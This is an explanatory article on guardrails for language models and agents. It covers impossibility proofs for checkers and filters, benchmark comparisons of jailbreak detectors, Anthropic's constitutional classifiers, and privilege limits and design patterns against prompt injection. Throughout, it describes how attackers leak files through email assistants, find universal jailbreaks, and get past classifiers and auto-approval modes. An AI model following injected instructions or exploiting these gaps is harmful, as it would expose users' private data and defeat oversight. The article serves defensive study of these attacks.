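NIST's recommendations are more moderate than the headline. It advises organisations to keep working on security after launch. This means having testers, known as red teams, keep looking for new attacks, updating the guardrails against what they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. This is sensible advice for a system that accepts open-ended language, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

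### Programs that no rulebook can clear

A firmer impossibility result applies to the narrower task of judging a program by reading its code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has a rulebook and must support every verdict with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. For example, if a program breaks a rule after 50 steps, the number 50 is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can run the program for 50 steps and see it.

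Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a certain safe, and the assistant submits a program that amounts to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". The program will eventually open the safe if the puzzle has a solution; otherwise it will search forever and the safe will stay shut. To certify that the program follows the rule, the gatekeeper would have to establish that the search never ends.

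Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. Watching a program run can show that it stops, but not that it never will. A rulebook that certified every safe program would also certify every search that never ends, which Turing's result rules out. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but nobody has proved this claim, known as Goldbach's conjecture. Certifying this short, readable program as safe would settle the conjecture.

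He examines two more rules and finds that they are harder to check:

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Under the second rule, even a leak can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a number when the secret is 0 and has so far published nothing when the secret is 1. It may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slow.

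Pérez-Acle's theorem is consistent with a gatekeeper that never lets an unsafe program run, since one that refuses everything meets that standard. He shows that a gatekeeper that admits only certified programs must turn away some safe ones. Some loss of utility is therefore unavoidable, but it becomes a security failure only if the gatekeeper is required to admit every safe program.

One of his constructions shows that safe programs the rulebook fails to certify are easy to find. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program cannot certify this one, because doing so would make it unsafe. The search therefore fails, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program is about as long as the rulebook's own checking code, so a longer rulebook still has an exception of this kind,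 though a longer one.

#### Time limits

Real systems stop programs after a set time, so a gatekeeper can always find out whether a program will open the safe before then. If the limit is an hour, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can always finish much sooner. An attacker can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, waits for the verdict and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well before the hour is up, the program has time to do this, and the verdict is wrong.

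The same reasoning applies to machines with finite memory. A program with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* states, so in principle a checker could follow it until it stops or repeats a state. With only 100 bits, that could take about 10³⁰ steps.

#### What a gatekeeper can still promise

A gatekeeper rarely has to admit every safe program. Let *P* be the programs that the rules permit, *O* those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and *A* those that it does admit. It does its job if

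*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

which means that it admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some set *A* between *O* and *P* has a membership test that always finishes. If the only obligation is to admit programs that load a number and return it, the test is trivial. If the obligation covers every safe program, there is no such test.

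Engineers already work this way. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. The Ethereum blockchain limits how much computation each transaction may use. A runtime monitor blocks a forbidden operation if the program attempts it, without having to judge the program in advance.

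However, simple lists can exclude a lot of useful work. Pérez-Acle tested some on every miniature program with three, four or five internal states. A list that admitted only programs containing no forbidden operation never admitted an unsafe program, but the share of safe programs it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent at three states to 47.3 per cent at five. For confidentiality, the share admitted by a list of programs that publish nothing fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. Better lists exist for such small programs, so these figures measure how much a crude list excludes, not how much the theorem requires a list to exclude.

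#### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs and tested them by running each for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest he generated, an 8-step test wrongly cleared 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Tests for confidentiality, however long, still wrongly rejected a small share of compliant programs, up to 0.37 per cent, because these programs published the same endless sequence at different speeds depending on the secret.

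Pérez-Acle then wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. Of eight checkers, the one that ran the program for the whole time allowed was right every time, and the other seven were wrong at every time limit he tried. One of the seven refused everything, which was harmless because the program it wrongly refused would have left the safe shut. The other checkers' errors included approving programs that then opened the safe. He warns that random instruction sequences are not a sample of what deployed agents write, so the percentages do not estimate real risks. The results do show that a check can be almost perfect on ordinary cases and useless against someone who knows how it works.

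How much this matters depends on the system. Pérez-Acle describes something close to a coding agent that submits programs in a general-purpose language to a gatekeeper, which must approve them from the text alone. The email assistant is different because it can only request a search or a message, and software can inspect each request as it arrives. His "forbidden operation" is also a precisely specified event. Sending mail to an outside address qualifies, but sending something the company would regret is too vague to count.

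### Filters with less computing power than the model

A prompt filter judges text rather than programs, but it too has limited time, which is enough for another impossibility result. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that there are models that no fast filter can protect.

Ball and colleagues consider a powerful language model that its users do not trust, with a filter in front of it. The filter's builders can train it and try prompts on the model, but in use the filter lacks full access to the model's internals. It must accept ordinary harmless prompts with high probability, so it cannot simply refuse everything. It must also run significantly faster than the model. They defend this last condition on practical grounds. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the model's owner could use the filter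 instead, and someone would still have to make sure that the filter was safe.

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can seal quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers have several candidates, which rest on unproven assumptions about what computers cannot do quickly. If such puzzles exist, then for any varied source of harmless prompts, some model has a source of harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell apart from the harmless source. This is because the filter, unlike the model, does not have time to open the puzzle.

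The theorem applies only when the harmless prompts are varied, so it does not cover the bank's menu of 100 questions. A filter can compare each prompt with the menu and reject any that isn't on it. This method doesn't work for an assistant that lets users write any prompt they like.

Two further theorems cover filters with far more computing time, up to any polynomial in the size of the problem. They rest on weaker assumptions about cryptography but a stronger one about the model, which someone must have built to work with attackers, either by sharing a secret key with them or by having a public key they can use. These theorems could matter to a company that installs a model from a supplier it has reason to distrust.

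Ball and colleagues also consider filters on output. They show that for any model there is a second model, and a standard of harm, for which no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result depends on harm being hard to recognise, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. For instance, it is easy to check whether a message is going to an outside address, but it may not be easy to check whether a long business plan will quietly exclude certain customers, which is close to their own example. A final theorem extends the result on prompts to filters that can rewrite text as well as reject it, under an extra assumption about watermarks that survive editing.

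These theorems are about specially constructed models. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have led to real attacks. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million in Ethereum's currency through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a reason to take the result seriously, but it does not show that any model now in use has the weakness. The theorems show that filters outside the model cannot be relied on for every possible model, which is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that such filters cannot achieve safety.

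Filters do have less computing power than the models they protect, because companies choose smaller, cheaper filters to limit the cost and delay added to each request. A model may therefore interpret text that its filter cannot. Giving the filter more computing power, or access to the model's internal workings, should narrow this gap, and the theorem about fast filters outside the model would not necessarily apply to such a filter.

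### Worst cases and typical cases

All the proofs concern worst cases. They address whether a guardrail fails on at least one input, or for at least one model, rather than how often it fails in use. An adaptive attacker looks for the worst case but still has to find it. Similarly, every password-protected account has a string of characters that opens it, but a long random password is secure because finding it would take too many guesses.

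A guardrail could be secure in the same way if the prompts that defeat it were rare and hard to find. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 99.4 per cent at the 5 per cent bypass rate used earlier. None of the theorems rules out such a guardrail for the models that companies use. Anyone can calculate how many guesses a random password requires, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, but nobody has a comparable calculation for prompts, where a near miss may show the attacker what to change. Researchers would therefore have to test by experiment whether a guardrail can make these prompts hard enough to find.

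Theory does rule out some products that a buyer might hope for. No gatekeeper can read the code of arbitrary programs and approve every safe one while rejecting every unsafe one. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no single design for a fast external filter can protect every possible model while still accepting varied language. Better engineers, a better standard or a larger budget would not make either product possible.

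A company can avoid both limits by accepting a narrower range of requests, refusing some harmless work, or blocking a forbidden action when the system attempts it. For example, blocking every message from the email assistant to an outside address would require no judgement about wording, but the assistant could no longer write to clients.

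## Guardrails that detect attacks

Detection guardrails try to tell attacks from ordinary business, which a company needs if it wants its assistant to keep writing to clients. The theorems don't establish how well such a guardrail could work with the models and text that companies have, so the case for these guardrails depends on measurement.

### From input to decision

A detection guardrail takes an input, such as a prompt, a retrieved email or a draft answer, and computes a score for how harmful the text seems. Software then compares the score with a threshold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, write the rule for a prompt *P* as

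*d*(*P*) = 1 if *s*(*P*) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where *s* is the score and τ is the threshold. If *d* is 1, the system blocks the prompt and returns a stock refusal. If *d* is 0, the prompt goes on to the model.

Their own detector shows one way to produce a score. It asks a language model to grade the prompt's maliciousness from 0 to 9, then averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rather than using only the digit the model would write. If the model puts 70 per cent on 8 and 30 per cent on 6, the score is 7.4. A second request asks how harmless the prompt is, and the detector reverses that grade before averaging the two scores. A harmlessness grade of 2 becomes 7, so the final score is 7.2, and a threshold of 5 would block the prompt. Whoever deploys the detector chooses the threshold and can change it without retraining.

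Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. The simplest are keyword filters, which look for listed words or patterns. They are fast, anyone can see why they blocked something, and they work well for text with a fixed form, such as phone numbers and email addresses. But they miss any attack whose wording isn't listed, and they block harmless requests that contain a listed word. For example, a filter that blocks the word "poison" also blocks a parent who asks whether a berry their child ate could poison them.

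Small trained classifiers learn from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, so they can recognise wording that nobody listed. Meta's Prompt Guard, which anyone can download, has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. OpenAI's Moderation service is a commercial example. Some classifiers use the protected model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so only someone with access to those activations can run them.

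The third type uses a language model as a judge. Open examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, the research model WildGuard, and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Anthropic runs judges made from its own Claude models. Judges are better at interpreting text than small classifiers, but they cost more to run, and attackers can write text that targets the judge too. Wang and colleagues tried 203 prompt injections on several judges. None diverted a judge from its task, but the judges were only modestly good at recognising the injections as attacks.

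### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's systems receive one million inputs a day and ten of them are attacks. The company's detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On average, it catches 9.5 attacks a day. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless inputs, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged inputs is an attack.

Staff would need 500 hours a day to review the flags at three minutes each. The company could block every flagged input automatically, but 10,000 harmless requests would fail each day. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the flags to be real attacks, assuming 95 per cent of attacks were still caught.

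The problem is that attacks are rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. If 10,000 of the million inputs were attacks, the same detector would catch 9,500 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. A buyer therefore can't work out how many alarms will be real from a vendor's detection and false positive rates alone.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. With invented figures for one detector and ten attacks a day, the choice might look like this:

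| Threshold | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Attacks missed per day | False alarms per day | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 5% | 0.1 | 50,000 | 5,050 |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 100 | 20 |

The best row depends on the organisation. A company that handles dangerous biological data might accept the first, while a shop might prefer the last for customer service. Only a better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once.

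Anthropic faced this choice with a detector for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds of an early version for maximum security, and it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai. For a later version, they tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while adding at most half a percentage point of false positives on a set of real multi-turn conversations. The limit was a looser 5 per cent on two other sets of prompts.

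### Thirteen guardrails compared

Wang and colleagues measured the security, efficiency and utility of nine guardrails in 13 versions. They tested them against nine kinds of jailbreak, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as the target. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if its answer got a 5. For efficiency, they measured the added delay and memory use. For utility, they counted false positives on harmless prompts, including 1,000 that merely sound dangerous.

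The table lists seven of the 13 versions. The scores for delay, memory and false positives run from 0 for the worst of the 13 to 1 for the best.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Attacks the guardrail passed | Delay score | Memory score | False-positive score | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 |
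| Llama Guard, checking answers | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2 |
| WildGuard, checking answers | 15.8% | 15.8% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 4 |
| WildGuard, checking prompts | 14.3% | 35.2% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 6 |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 11 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 12 |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 13 |

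The guardrail with the lowest attack success rate ranked last overall, and the top-ranked one let through about 60 per cent of attacks. This is because the overall rank averages five scores equally, and three of them concern cost or convenience. On the two security scores alone, GuardReasoner would rank first when used to check answers. Prompt Guard's attack success rate is much lower than the share of attacks it let through, because the model it protected refused many of them.

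Checking answers usually produces fewer false alarms, because the judge has both the prompt and the answer. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10 per cent of the dangerous-sounding prompts when given only the prompt, and less than 5 per cent when also given the answer. Checking answers is slower, because the judge has to wait for them. A version of SelfDefend, which looks for harmful passages within a prompt, had the highest false-positive rate, at 22.1 per cent.

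These averages combine very different results for different attacks. When GuardReasoner checked prompts, the average success rate for eight of the nine kinds of attack fell from 15.2 to 3.7 per cent. The ninth, an automated attack that spreads over several messages and adapts to the replies, succeeded 91 per cent of the time with no guardrail and 92 per cent with GuardReasoner. The best of the 13 versions only reduced its success rate to 64 per cent. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the prompt and compares the resulting answers, did worse on average than no guardrail, mostly because one kind of attack succeeded far more often with it.

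These were mostly research tools from 2025 or earlier. Their results show that a buyer could not install an open detector and expect it to stop a determined attacker, but are weaker evidence of what a large developer can achieve with its own model.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best evidence for detectors comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model generated harmful and harmless conversations from these rules. The researchers used these conversations and many variations of them to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data.

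The second classifier rescores the answer after each token and stops it as soon as the score passes the threshold. This lets the user start reading at once, whereas WildGuard needs the whole answer before classifying it.

Sharma and colleagues tested the early version, which refused 44 per cent of traffic, in a contest with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a forbidden area. None of the 113 reports showed answers to all ten set questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered.

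A later version, designed to be practical to use, cut the attack success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent in automated tests with questions about chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computation by 23.7 per cent. But the contest had tested a different system, so its result does not show that the later version would have withstood attacks from the same people. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that someone had found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty on the first generation.

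Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their testers had found that classifiers which judge prompts and answers separately miss some attacks that are recognisable from the whole exchange. The researchers therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both sides. This improved security but increased the compute needed for the safeguards by half, so they added a first stage that uses less. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, now scores every exchange. About 5.5 per cent of exchanges go on to a larger classifier, and the system combines its score with the probe's. The system would refuse about 500 exchanges in a million.

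The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so using both catches more attacks than using either alone.

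| | No classifiers | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate in automated tests | 86% | 4.4% | No figure on the same test |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | – | 0.38 points extra | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts by human testers | – | 0.0187 | 0.0051 |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The size of the fall in refusals depends on which version of the first-generation design is used as the baseline. The refusal rate fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent of traffic, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design with newer settings, it refused 0.073 per cent. Better tuning of the old design could therefore account for much of the improvement.

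The evidence for better security is weaker than the last row suggests, because it rests on a small number of vulnerabilities. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt first-generation system and one in 198,000 attempts on the successor. If the two systems were equally secure and every attempt had the same chance of finding a vulnerability, testers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 12 per cent of the time. No tester found a universal jailbreak in the successor in about 1,700 hours. Testers in the bounty programme for an intermediate version found none either, but experts outside the programme later broke that version with substantial effort and automated tools.

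Weapons questions are a favourable case for a detector because the forbidden subject is narrow and rare in ordinary traffic, and one success gives the attacker little. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps, with a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each. An attacker who needs ten detailed answers would then get all of them only 0.6 per cent of the time. By contrast, an attacker targeting the email assistant needs to succeed only once, and the forbidden act is sending a file, which the assistant does legitimately all day.

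### How much effort an attack now takes

A detector that experts can break may still be worth having if breaking it takes long enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time in the second model as in the first. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

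These figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell. They measure all of a model's safeguards together, including trained refusals, so the results can't be attributed to detectors alone. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and it reports that jailbreaking takes more effort than before only for certain models and certain kinds of request. A developer that works hard to block requests about biological weapons may have done little to block requests about fraud.

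Several hours of expert work is a modest obstacle for some attackers. The one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's successor system took 30 hours to find, or $6,000 of work at an assumed $200 an hour. That would deter a casual attacker but not a foreign intelligence service. The finder can also share the vulnerability, so others can exploit it at almost no cost until the developer notices and retrains the classifier.

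Attacks that evade guardrails may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions and applied two attacks that could evade the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. Such a model would be of little use to an attacker who cannot check its answers. The researchers warn that the size of the loss varies a lot, so someone may find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

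### The claim that guardrails do not work

Sander Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that the whole market is selling detectors that "don't work" and make their buyers overconfident. He ran HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attack prompts. Like the vendors, he has a commercial interest, since he sells security courses and testing.

He begins with the number of possible prompts, which he puts at a one followed by a million zeros for a model like GPT-5. A detector that stops 99 per cent of them still misses more than anyone could test. This is true but proves little, because the number of possible prompts, like the number of possible passwords, does not show how hard it is to find one that works.

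His evidence about evaluation is better. Vendors usually test a detector on a fixed list of prompts written to attack something else, but he and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic found that defences did far worse against attackers who adapted to them. He also says people in the industry have told him privately that they doubt many of the products work well, partly because vendors test mostly in English.

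Schulhoff disagrees that a detector is worthwhile if it slows attackers down. He says people in his live contests kept going until they got through, even when a guardrail made it take somewhat longer. But contestants set out to break guardrails and lose only time if they fail, whereas a criminal who can choose among many companies may leave after an hour. The contests show that detectors do not stop persistent people, but they cannot measure how many real attackers are persistent.

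Delay also helps a defender who uses the time to respond. At the 5 per cent bypass rate used earlier, an attacker with 100 attempts is almost certain to get through. If the company closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. However, the attacker may open more accounts, and an outsider who attacks by email has no account to close. False alarms also limit this method. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an honest employee who makes 300 requests can expect three blocks on average, enough to close the account.

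In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, Jeff Crume describes model developers' efforts to safeguard their models as "a losing battle" but adds that this "doesn't mean that it's not worth fighting". Crume is an engineer at IBM, which sells security products.

Schulhoff's position is also less sweeping than his slogan, since he thinks very specific guardrails may have some use, for instance to stop a chatbot from discussing competitors. He sees no point in a company adding a detector to a simple chatbot with no access to data or tools, because a user who wants harmful text can get it from the underlying model elsewhere. Only the model's developer can prevent this, and only if it keeps the model on its own servers. In his contests, agents were easier to attack than models guarding weapons information. He suggests this is because it is easier to tell a model never to do something than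 to do it only sometimes. The Anthropic results, which come from the easier task, are consistent with this.

### Are better detectors the bottleneck?

The argument that they are needs four premises:

1. Current detectors miss many attacks or raise too many false alarms.
2. Developers can make them much better at a reasonable cost.
3. Better detectors would prevent much of the harm that attacks now cause.
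4. The same money would prevent less harm if companies spent it on something else.

The first premise is true. The open detectors that Wang and colleagues tested meet neither of its criteria, and even a 1 per cent false-positive rate is too high for most companies when attacks are rare.

The second holds for questions about weapons put to a model that its developer controls. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent in a year without any sign of weaker security. Nobody has shown a comparable result for prompt injection, where the text the detector must catch can look like a normal request from a colleague.

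Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of harm. When a model explains how to make a weapon, the text itself is the harm. The model needs no file or tool to produce it, so there is no permission to take away. The developer can train the model to refuse or try to keep the knowledge out of it, but once a jailbreak succeeds, only a detector can keep the answer from the user. Detection is plausibly the bottleneck for this kind of harm. The email assistant, however, does harm through its actions, which a company can restrict without recognising the attack.

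For agents, the fourth premise needs a comparison between detectors and tighter limits on what the system can do, since those limits partly substitute for detection. Sharma, Cunningham and Wang all compare detectors only with other detectors or with no detector.

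## Guardrails that limit what an AI system can do

The email assistant can leak a file only if it can open the file and has some way to send it out. A company can restrict both without detecting any attacks. Designers of this kind of guardrail assume that some injections will succeed and build the rest of the system to limit what those injections can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of this principle, in which once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so it proposes agents that can do fewer things.

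### Access rights and tool calls

Least privilege applies to the assistant's tools as well as its files. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools that its current task needs. When the employee asks for a summary of recent mail, which doesn't require sending anything, the software can withhold the send tool so that an injected request to send a file fails. If the employee asks for a reply, however, the send tool has to be available. Even a few innocuous tools can be enough for an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only find and move files, where an injection could still make it move sensitive documents to a public drive.

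Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, recommend checking permissions when an AI system retrieves files, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. The software runs each search with the user's permissions and filters the results before they reach the model. An employee then can't talk the assistant into showing salary files that they couldn't open themselves.

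As in the payroll example, this does little against the outsider's email unless the assistant has less access than the employee. The company can also remove access that the employee never needed. Madhu Shashanka of Concentric AI recommends doing this before connecting an assistant. He argues in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* that an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read.

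OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that giving an agent access to a system does not settle what it may do there. Under default-deny, the software refuses every tool call that no rule permits. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this the most critical design pattern for agent security, and it works even when an injection controls the model's output. They suggest running the rules in a policy engine, a program outside the model that evaluates each call, and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as options.

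Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of such a rule, written for Open Policy Agent, that covers messages to a group channel. If no untrusted text has influenced the call, the engine allows it. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may read its contents. If some may not, it asks the user.

The engine works out who may read a message from labels on the data. Suppose Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco asking about them. Priya's email carries the label {Alex, Priya} and Marco's carries {Alex, Marco}. Only people on both lists may read text that draws on both emails, and

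{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the assistant may not send the answer to Marco without approval. This prevents a leak even though Marco is a colleague and attacked nothing. But the rule is only as good as the lists. If the company has shared its payroll file with all staff by mistake, the engine will let the assistant send it to any of them.

Isolation limits what the agent's process can reach. A sandbox, for example, can block access to most files and network addresses, whatever command the agent runs. Isolation matters most for agents that execute code. It would help the email assistant mainly if the assistant opened attachments. SC Media notes that a sandboxed agent that needs both secrets and internet access can still leak the secrets. A separate program can keep passwords out of the agent's reach by making network calls for it. This would protect the mailbox password, but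 not the mail the assistant has to read.

### Approval fatigue

Human approval seems to suit the email assistant, since an employee who asked for a reply will probably be willing to check it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider checking a low burden on a desktop computer but a much greater one through a voice interface. They also warn that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

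People who approve actions all day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it.

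Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether a command may run. Auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers may also have had less to lose than people working on their own machines. Still, with a result this low, it is hard to treat routine approval as a strong guardrail for coding agents. Microsoft likewise warns that relying on people to approve consequential actions scales poorly and makes them less vigilant. Approval may work better for an employee who sends only a few drafted emails a day. A policy engine can help keep requests rare by asking the employee only when an action breaks a rule.

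Auto mode replaces a human check with a detection guardrail, so it has the weaknesses of detection guardrails. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. Later in August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he says gets past auto mode 80 per cent of the time. The attack exploited the agent's working environment rather than injecting instructions, so it does not contradict the test. In a few runs, the model tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no passwords or keys.

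### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quick way to decide which agents need restrictions. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

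The rule builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can receive an attacker's instructions, find private data and send it to the attacker. The email assistant has all three, and Meta uses a similar one to show how a developer could remove any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders. It could work without private data, which would make it almost useless for managing an inbox. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the message.

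Restricting recipients seems to be the least disruptive option, but a rule that trusts all internal addresses would still allow some harmful messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may want the assistant to write to one of the user's coworkers, for instance asking them to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and warns that an agent can satisfy it and still fail, for example when a user approves a request without reading it. The rule also does not prevent milder harm, such as false information in an answer. It allows an agent to change its combination during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, the agent could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta concedes that the rule is a poor fit for some popular uses, including agents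 that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

### Six design patterns

The rule of two does not specify how to build an agent that has to read untrusted text and then act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building one, most of which separate choosing actions from reading outside text.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker could still do |
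|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through outside data, since the model does not read it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model, without dangerous tools, reads each document and returns a restricted answer such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
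| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text and returns results that the planner cannot see | Change those results |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

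An action-selector would make the email assistant safe but less useful, because it could open the inbox or show today's calendar but not summarise anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three other patterns for this assistant: plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. They expect little loss of usefulness, because the choice and order of the assistant's actions should rarely depend on what an email contains. However, none of the three prevents an injection from corrupting the text of a reply. If the assistant has searched recent mail for an answer, that text could contain hidden confidential information.

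### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in a paper from Google DeepMind, combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels and policies. It grew out of the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed for assistants with access to private data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the newer system with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

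1. A planning model receives the request but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, with steps to fetch the email, extract an address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the planner.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
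4. The interpreter labels the email as untrusted. It gives the address the same label, because the address came from the email.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one that the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

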